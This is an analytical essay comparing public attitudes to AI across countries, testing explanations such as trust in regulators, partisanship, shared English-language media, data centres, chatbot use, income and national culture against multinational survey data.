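People who expect their government to restrain reckless companies have less reason to fear what those companies build. If this trust affects how much people worry about AI, worry should be highest where trust is lowest, and the United States fits that pattern. In an Ipsos survey of 30 countries in spring 2025, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and the highest was 81% in Singapore, according to Stanford HAI.

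Britain's ranking on trust differs between surveys. Ipsos put British trust at 39%, fourth from the bottom and close to the American level. In a Pew survey from the same months, Poushter and colleagues found that 57% of Britons trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, slightly above the median of 55% and well above the American 44%.

| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI responsibly (Ipsos) | Trust their country to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | Net view of AI's impact on society (YouGov) |
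|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 44% | −23 |
| Britain | 39% | 57% | −23 |
| Canada | 40% | 64% | −2 |
| France | 42% | 47% | −13 |
| Australia | 46% | 65% | −10 |
| Netherlands | 48% | 68% | +2 |
| Germany | 49% | 70% | −5 |
| Italy | 50% | 37% | +3 |
| Spain | 55% | 55% | +20 |
| Poland | 61% | 53% | +1 |

"Government" probably makes people think of the party in power, while "country" can include courts, regulators and parliament. That would help explain why Pew found so much more trust among Canadians than Ipsos did. It can't fully explain the gap between the surveys, because Pew found less trust among Argentines, 33% compared with 61% in Ipsos' survey.

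Whether trust seems to explain the differences between countries depends on which measure of trust is used. A *correlation* runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two things are unrelated. Across these ten countries, the correlation between Ipsos' trust figures and YouGov's scores is 0.77, which is more than chance would normally produce. With Pew's trust figures, it is 0.11, which is close to none.

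Pew's trust figures correlate more strongly with answers to Pew's own question about AI in daily life. Across all 25 countries, trust and the share of people who are mainly concerned have a correlation of −0.51, so people in more trusting countries tend to worry less. But much of that correlation comes from the two extremes, Greece, where only 22% trust their country to regulate AI, and India, where 89% do. Without them, the correlation shrinks to −0.35, which could be due to chance.

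Distrust and worry also go together within countries. In Britain, 67% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted the country to regulate it, compared with 47% of those who were mainly concerned. This doesn't show that distrust causes worry, because someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may well doubt that any regulator could cope with it.

Distrust might even make AI more attractive. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, describe two rival mechanisms. In the "stewardship pathway", people welcome AI because they trust institutions to manage it. In the "substitution pathway", they welcome it because they distrust the people in charge and would prefer a machine. Nigeria may be an example of substitution, since only 46% of people there trust their country to regulate AI and only 24% are mainly concerned about it. But the survey Flanders and Nungsari analyse didn't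 include a question about whether people wanted AI to replace any particular institution, so it can't show which mechanism is at work.

A review, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), also links high support for AI in India, Singapore and Taiwan to trust in institutions, and low support in France, the Czech Republic and Poland to distrust, economic insecurity and ethical worries. Poland fits this explanation poorly, since Ipsos found that Poles trusted their government on AI more than any of the other nine publics in the table did.

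People could also trust Parliament to write good rules for AI companies and still not want the state to use AI itself, for example to decide on pensions. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reported that 40% of UK adults trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector at all.

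On extreme risk, the trust explanation matches one result. Of the six countries in Public First's September poll, Germany and Spain were the two where clearly fewer people saw a risk of destruction, and they are also the two most trusting of the six in Ipsos' survey. However, a random guess would pick the right two countries one time in fifteen, and Pew's figures do not fit the pattern because they show more trust in Canada than in Spain.

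### Party division

Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar subject from the politicians they already support. If AI becomes a party issue, one side's voters can turn against it quickly and shift the national average. If this explains why countries differ, the gap between them should appear mostly among left-wing voters or mostly among right-wing voters.

Mandate's nine-country survey gives some support to the left-wing version. Social Europe reported that up to 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while positive and neutral answers dominated among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. The article concludes that left-wing hostility to AI is Anglo-American, not European.

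Even if party division fully explained the American left's views, at least half of the 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans would remain. Suppose progressive voters make up half of all Americans and 57% of them see harm. Since 50% of all Americans see harm, 43% of the other half must see it, which is 8 points above the continental average of 35%. If progressives are less than half the population, the figure for everyone else is even higher.

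In Britain, however, the same assumptions leave 35% of people other than left-wing voters seeing harm, exactly the continental average, so left-wing voters could in principle account for the whole British gap. But it is hard to see which politicians they would be following. According to the Economics Observatory, the Labour government and the Conservative governments before it both courted AI developers, and only the Greens struck a more cautious tone. In the United States, the senators Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Edward Markey pushed for a halt to building data centres. British progressives may have picked up their hostility from American ones, in which case it would owe more to shared media than to British party politics.

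Party division looks even weaker as an explanation of concern about extreme risk. It fits the rise in worry about extinction among American liberals since 2023 well, but in Britain this worry has not clearly belonged to either side of politics. In 2024, Reform UK voters were among the Britons most likely to name AI as a cause of extinction, and people from several parties signed the British letter calling for a ban on superintelligence.

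### Shared language and media

Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger and Dario Amodei all gave their warnings in English, so British, Canadian, Irish and Australian readers could follow the story as it happened, in the same words and often on the same websites as Americans. If sharing a language affects public concern, people in English-speaking countries should react sooner and more strongly than others, and the difference should shrink as translated coverage spreads.

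English is widely spoken in all six countries that Gallup's researcher named to Gault as the most worried, which may point to a link between the language and worry. It is the main language in four of them and an official language in Malta, and most people in the Netherlands speak it well. But the list may just reflect which Western countries Gallup had finished surveying.

Singapore is strong evidence against the explanation that people worry more about AI where they can read American warnings in English. English is Singapore's main working language, and Singaporeans can read these warnings as soon as they appear, yet they are among the most optimistic people in the world about AI. Italians and Greeks also count against the explanation, because they were about as concerned as Americans in 2025 even though English is not their main language.

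In September 2026, the French were about as likely as Americans to see a risk of destruction, which is also evidence against a strong version of the theory. Translation may have delayed the news, but only briefly, since French technology sites were reporting polls about AI within days.

Canada offers a better test of the language explanation than any comparison of whole countries. French-speaking Quebecers have the same federal government and national AI policy as other Canadians but follow different newspapers and broadcasters. If English-speaking Canadians had become much more worried than French-speaking Quebecers by the end of September, and the two groups then converged, the language explanation would look strong. Switzerland and Belgium could provide similar tests, but the original warnings were not in German, French or Dutch.

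### Data centres and other visible costs

In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said that a data centre next door would be bad news. Social Europe put the European figures at between a third and a half of that, or roughly 21% to 32%. People who associate data centres with higher electricity bills and heavy water use have a reason to dislike AI even if they have never used a chatbot. Social Europe adds that the wave of job losses attributed to AI had not yet begun in Europe, so AI's harms there were still mostly hypothetical.

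This explanation predicts that places with many data centres will be the most hostile to AI, and that their complaints will be about bills, water and work. It also predicts that hostility to AI will grow as hostility to data centres does, but the American evidence contradicts that. Between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points, while the share of respondents expecting AI to harm the country did not rise.

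Britain is another difficulty for the data-centre explanation. Social Europe gives no separate British figure for opposition to local data centres, but if Britain is among the European countries at 32% or less, Britons were almost as negative about AI as Americans but about half as likely to oppose a local data centre. The Irish rank near the top for worry, which fits the data-centre and media explanations equally well, since data centres use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity and the country is English-speaking.

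Even where data centres turn people against AI, the centres themselves give little reason to fear extinction. The most likely link is an indirect one, where a campaign against a local data centre may expose people to activists and articles that also discuss the risk of extinction.

### Use of chatbots

Familiarity might make AI less frightening. In Mandate's survey, 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 47% of Americans and 37% of Britons, and Spaniards are the most positive of the three about AI. Social Europe attributes the lower American and British figures to scepticism, since AI is so prominent in both countries' media that ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

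Other evidence links use and attitudes less clearly. Americans use chatbots more than Britons do but are no less negative about AI. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* found that weekly use for work was almost the same in Spain (29%), Canada (28%) and the United States (27%), so use at work doesn't explain why Spaniards and Americans differ. Denmark doesn't fit the pattern at all. Microsoft's estimates, reported by the Economics Observatory, put AI use there under 30%, below the British figure of around 35%, yet three times as many Danes thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks as thought the reverse.

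Heavy AI use doesn't remove worry. Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026) reported that 68% of Americans who used AI daily were worried about it. Gallup conducted the interviews between April and July, before the September warnings.

Gallup found a strong relationship between AI use and attitudes across its 37 countries. Frequent users trusted AI more and worried about it less. But Gallup interviewed each person once, and its researchers told Gault that they don't know whether frequent use changes people's attitudes or their attitudes affect how often they use AI.

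Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 50 use AI every day and 50 don't, and that 20 of the users and 30 of the non-users are worried about it. Perhaps 60 people were worried at the start, 30 in each group, and ten users relaxed once they had tried it. Or perhaps only 50 people were ever worried, and they were less willing to start using it. A survey taken today would have the same result in both cases, because a single survey can't measure how many people were worried before anyone used AI. Age could also produce the pattern even if neither explanation is true, because young people in most countries are keener on new technology and less worried about it.

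British evidence suggests that the link between trust and use arises at least partly because distrust keeps people from using AI. In a poll by Ipsos and a think tank, reported in the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 38% gave lack of trust as a barrier to adopting AI. Ipsos interviewed a probability sample of 3,727 people and, according to its own report on the survey, *What the UK thinks about AI*, views of AI as a risk or an opportunity varied with how often people used it. People can be wrong about why they avoid something, but these results are some reason to doubt that giving the British public chatbots would make them less worried.

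Researchers could settle the question by giving free access and training to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves a few months later. They would need to ask about extinction separately, because someone who learns that a chatbot writes a good cover letter may stop worrying about their job application but also start to wonder what the next model will be able to do.

### Building AI and expecting growth from it

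Social Europe suggests that continental Europeans are calmer partly because Europe doesn't lead in building the most advanced models. That would explain why Americans are more negative, since they live near the companies and hear insiders' warnings first. But China builds frontier models too, and its public was among the most excited about AI in Ipsos' 2025 survey, so building frontier AI doesn't seem to determine how a country's public feels about it.

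The economic version of the explanation has more evidence to support it. In Ipsos figures reported by the Economics Observatory, every country with income per person below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI, while richer countries were more doubtful. The Observatory's article lists three possible reasons. Poorer countries may hope to use AI to skip stages of development and make up for missing skills. Workers in rich countries may know more about information technology and so be more aware of its dangers. Rich countries also have more of the office and service jobs that chatbots can do. GZERO Media similarly linked optimism in developing countries to expectations of growth.

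*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compared senior professionals' average pay in 2022 with attitudes to AI in 2025 across 37 countries. Where that pay was higher, fewer people tended to think that AI's benefits exceeded its risks (a correlation of −0.44). The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for the share of people with degrees. Well-paid lawyers and engineers plausibly have more to lose from AI that does expert work, and low-paid beginners more to gain. Senior pay accounts for about 19% of the variation between countries (the square of the correlation), so most of it has some other cause.

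The link with income predates ChatGPT. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of eight countries, found that people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI's future effects. Data centres, chatbots and the quarrel between Amodei and Jensen Huang therefore can't have caused the pattern.

But there are large exceptions. Singapore and Denmark are rich and hopeful about AI, while Brazil is much poorer and was nearly as concerned as the United States in Pew's survey. Expecting growth is also weak evidence that someone isn't worried about extinction. An Indian engineer could reasonably expect AI to raise wages for ten years and then escape human control.

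### National mood

People in some countries may be pessimistic about AI because they are pessimistic about most things. Britain seems a likely example. *What is Work For?* (2026), based on a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in four democracies, describes high economic pessimism in Britain, where only 14% expected AI's economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. In Denmark, 82% were satisfied with their jobs, the highest rate of the four, and Danes were also the least afraid that AI would replace them. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons said AI products made them nervous.

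Most of these figures can't be used to test the explanation, because they are themselves about AI. Showing that mood matters requires a measure of mood unrelated to AI, and job satisfaction is the only one here. The Danish figure fits the explanation, but satisfied workers may fear AI less simply because their jobs are more secure.

A Gallup researcher suggested that stress may affect how people in Egypt and the Palestinian territories feel about AI, but Israel shows that a grim situation isn't enough by itself to make people worried about it. When Pew interviewed Israelis in early 2025, after more than a year of war, only 21% were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, one of the lowest shares in the survey. Among Israelis under 35, 46% were mainly excited.

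Mood could affect answers about extinction more than answers about everyday AI, because few people have direct evidence about extinction, so most may rely largely on their general outlook. Pollsters could check this cheaply by asking people in each country about an unrelated disaster, such as a supervolcano. If the French and the British were also unusually worried about supervolcanoes, pollsters would need to discount their answers on AI.

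### Cultural theory, nuclear power and modified food

*Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, is the best-known academic account of why societies fear different things. They argued that no society can attend to every danger it faces, so people choose which ones to worry about, partly to defend the kind of society they want. They also saw blaming someone for a danger as a way of arguing about how people should live.

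The later form of the theory sorts people by how strongly they are bound to a group and how far rank and rules limit what they may do. *Egalitarians* belong to strong groups with few ranks and are quick to see danger in the products of large companies. *Individualists* have weak ties and few rules, and tend to play down dangers that would justify regulation. *Hierarchists* belong to strong groups with many ranks and accept a risk if the proper authorities approve it. *Fatalists* live under rules made by others and see little point in worrying about what they can't control.

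If this theory holds for AI, egalitarians should be the most alarmed and individualists the least, and hierarchists should change their minds when respected experts do. The American pattern since 2023 fits fairly well, because liberals have grown more worried about extinction and conservatives have not. Flanders and Nungsari also cite earlier research in which individualism and egalitarianism shaped attitudes to AI. But left-wing Spaniards and Poles, who presumably include many egalitarians, weren't hostile to AI in Mandate's survey. And in tests on other risks, notably by the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, these worldviews explained only a small part of why some people worry more than others.

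If national attitudes to risk are lasting habits, the countries that feared earlier technologies should fear AI now. Europeans were often more alarmed than Americans about genetically modified food. The European Union approved almost no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, while Americans ate them with little protest. In Britain, too, newspapers wrote about "Frankenstein foods", and by the end of the 1990s supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

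Americans are now among the most negative about AI, people in much of continental Europe are less negative, and British opinion has moved closer to American opinion. A general European dread of new technology would have produced the opposite result. The British shift also doesn't fit the idea that Britons always think like Americans or always think like continental Europeans.

Nuclear power counts just as much against the idea of a fixed national character. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023 after decades of protest, while France still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Yet the French were more worried than the Germans about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 35% of the French and 29% of Germans were mainly concerned about it, and in September 2026 the French were clearly more likely to see a risk of destruction.

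Spain offers the best evidence that attitudes towards earlier technologies carry over to AI. It grows nearly all of the EU's genetically modified maize, and Spaniards are now unusually positive about AI. But the maize resists an insect that is a serious pest in parts of Spain, so its widespread use there may reflect farmers' needs more than public attitudes.

Trust in regulators fits the evidence on both genetically modified food and AI better than national character does. George Gaskell and colleagues found in *Worlds Apart?* (1999) that Americans had more confidence than Europeans in the bodies that regulated modified food. Europeans had good reason for doubt, because the British government had assured people for years that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" was safe, and then admitted in 1996 that it had probably infected humans. On AI, Americans trust their regulators least. In both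 cases the less trusting public was more alarmed, Europeans about modified food and Americans about AI.

This suggests that a country's relationship with its regulators can change within a generation, and that public fears may change with it. The political scientist David Vogel made a similar argument in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). He found that American rules on many health and environmental risks were stricter than European ones until about 1990, and that European rules then became stricter. If regulatory habits can reverse like that, it is doubtful how much of the current difference over AI is due to something as lasting as culture.

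### Britain against Spain

Comparing only two countries makes almost any explanation look plausible. Britain and Spain differ by 43 points on YouGov's score for AI's effect on society. Spaniards also trust their government more on AI (by 16 points in Ipsos' survey), use chatbots more (by 28 points), have lower salaries, read less English and have a left that isn't hostile to AI. Nearly all of these differences are in the direction that would explain the gap, but at most a few of them can be causing it.

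A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose that only trust and chatbot use matter, and that each extra point of trust raises a country's score by *t* and each extra point of use by *u*. Then

43 = 16*t* + 28*u*

Either trust alone (*t* = 2.7, *u* = 0) or use alone (*t* = 0, *u* ≈ 1.5) could explain the whole gap, and any mixture between these extremes fits exactly as well.

A third country helps a little. The United States has the same score as Britain, with 8 points less trust and 10 points more use, so 0 = −8*t* + 10*u*. Solving the two equations gives a *t* of about 1.1 and a *u* of about 0.9. But two equations with two unknowns almost always have a solution, even if the true cause is something else. Estimating the effects of seven explanations would take at least eight countries, and checking the estimates would take many more.

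Adding countries to the comparison gives limited help in separating the possible causes of concern, because they tend to occur together. Across Pew's 25 countries, income per person has a correlation of 0.81 with the share of people who have heard a lot about AI. Only about a third of the variation in awareness is therefore independent of income, and researchers can use only that third to test whether hearing about AI makes people worry.

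Choosing a different pair of countries can also reverse the conclusion. Comparing Canada with Japan would suggest that trust makes people more worried. Canadians trusted their country to regulate AI much more than the Japanese did (64% against 41%), and they were also more trusting in Ipsos' survey, but 45% of Canadians were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 28% of the Japanese.

Chance matches are more likely when there are many explanations and few countries. A worthless explanation has a one in fifteen chance of fitting Public First's poll, in which Germany and Spain were the two less worried countries. With seven worthless explanations that are independent of one another, the chance that at least one fits is about 38%. The match with Ipsos' trust figures is therefore weak evidence by itself, though it is worth following up.

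### Whether political culture matters much

The case against political culture is that countries may differ in their opinions of AI mainly because more people in some of them believe that science and technology make the world better. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not Britain or Spain, who said in 2024 and 2025 whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Belief in the benefits of science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer, and it was among the leading predictors in every country.

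*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, starts from the same expectation, that most differences between countries come from who lives there rather than how people there reason. It makes an exception for trust in the United States and China.

Broad values, such as religiosity, egalitarianism or distrust of authority, are also a poor guide to what an individual thinks of AI. Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their opinions on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across the groups. Even if half of respondents had been in the most favourable group and half in the least favourable, group membership would have accounted for less than 2% of the variation between individuals.

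Political culture also changes too slowly to explain how quickly opinion of AI has shifted. The share of Britons who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose by 13 points between August 2024 and June 2026.

A small effect on individuals can still be a large one on countries. The 2% figure corresponds to a 13-point gap between the most and least favourable groups, slightly more than the 11-point gap between American and British concern in Pew's survey (50% and 39%). Individual answers vary for many personal reasons that cancel out in a national average, but the effect of a shared value remains. A country with many more people from one group than its neighbour could easily differ from it by several points.

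The same value can also have different effects in different settings. Secular reasoning was associated with a more favourable view of AI in one of Flanders and Nungsari's groups and, though the evidence is weaker, with a less favourable view in another. Faith in science was most closely tied to opinion of AI in the more secular and liberal countries. People in the more religious and traditional countries viewed AI most favourably, though they were not especially keen on science. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), whose review *What Does the Public Think About AI?* concentrates on North America and Europe, also call geographic differences stark and warn against applying findings from one region to another.

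Trust in government may change slowly, but it can still contribute to sudden changes in public concern. It might have little effect while nobody is talking about AI, then determine how people react when a researcher resigns in alarm. A trusting public might assume that officials will deal with the problem, and a distrustful one that they won't. But this argument is hard to disprove without polls from several countries taken before and after such an event.

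Concern about extreme risk varies less between countries, at least within the West, so there is less for culture to explain. The six countries that Public First polled have very different levels of trust, party systems and histories with nuclear power, but their results were within about ten points of one another.

Outside the West, the question is more open. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) asked people in Germany and China what they expected AI to do within a decade. The destruction of humanity was among the three outcomes German participants thought least likely, but it wasn't in the Chinese participants' bottom three. Chinese participants were nonetheless more hopeful about AI's effect on relationships and sustainability, so their hope didn't come from ruling out human extinction. The German answers predate the warnings by about two years, and by November 2026 nearly half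 of Germans feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Differences in method probably explain some of that contrast, but if German opinion did change so much in two years, a lasting national culture is unlikely to be the reason.
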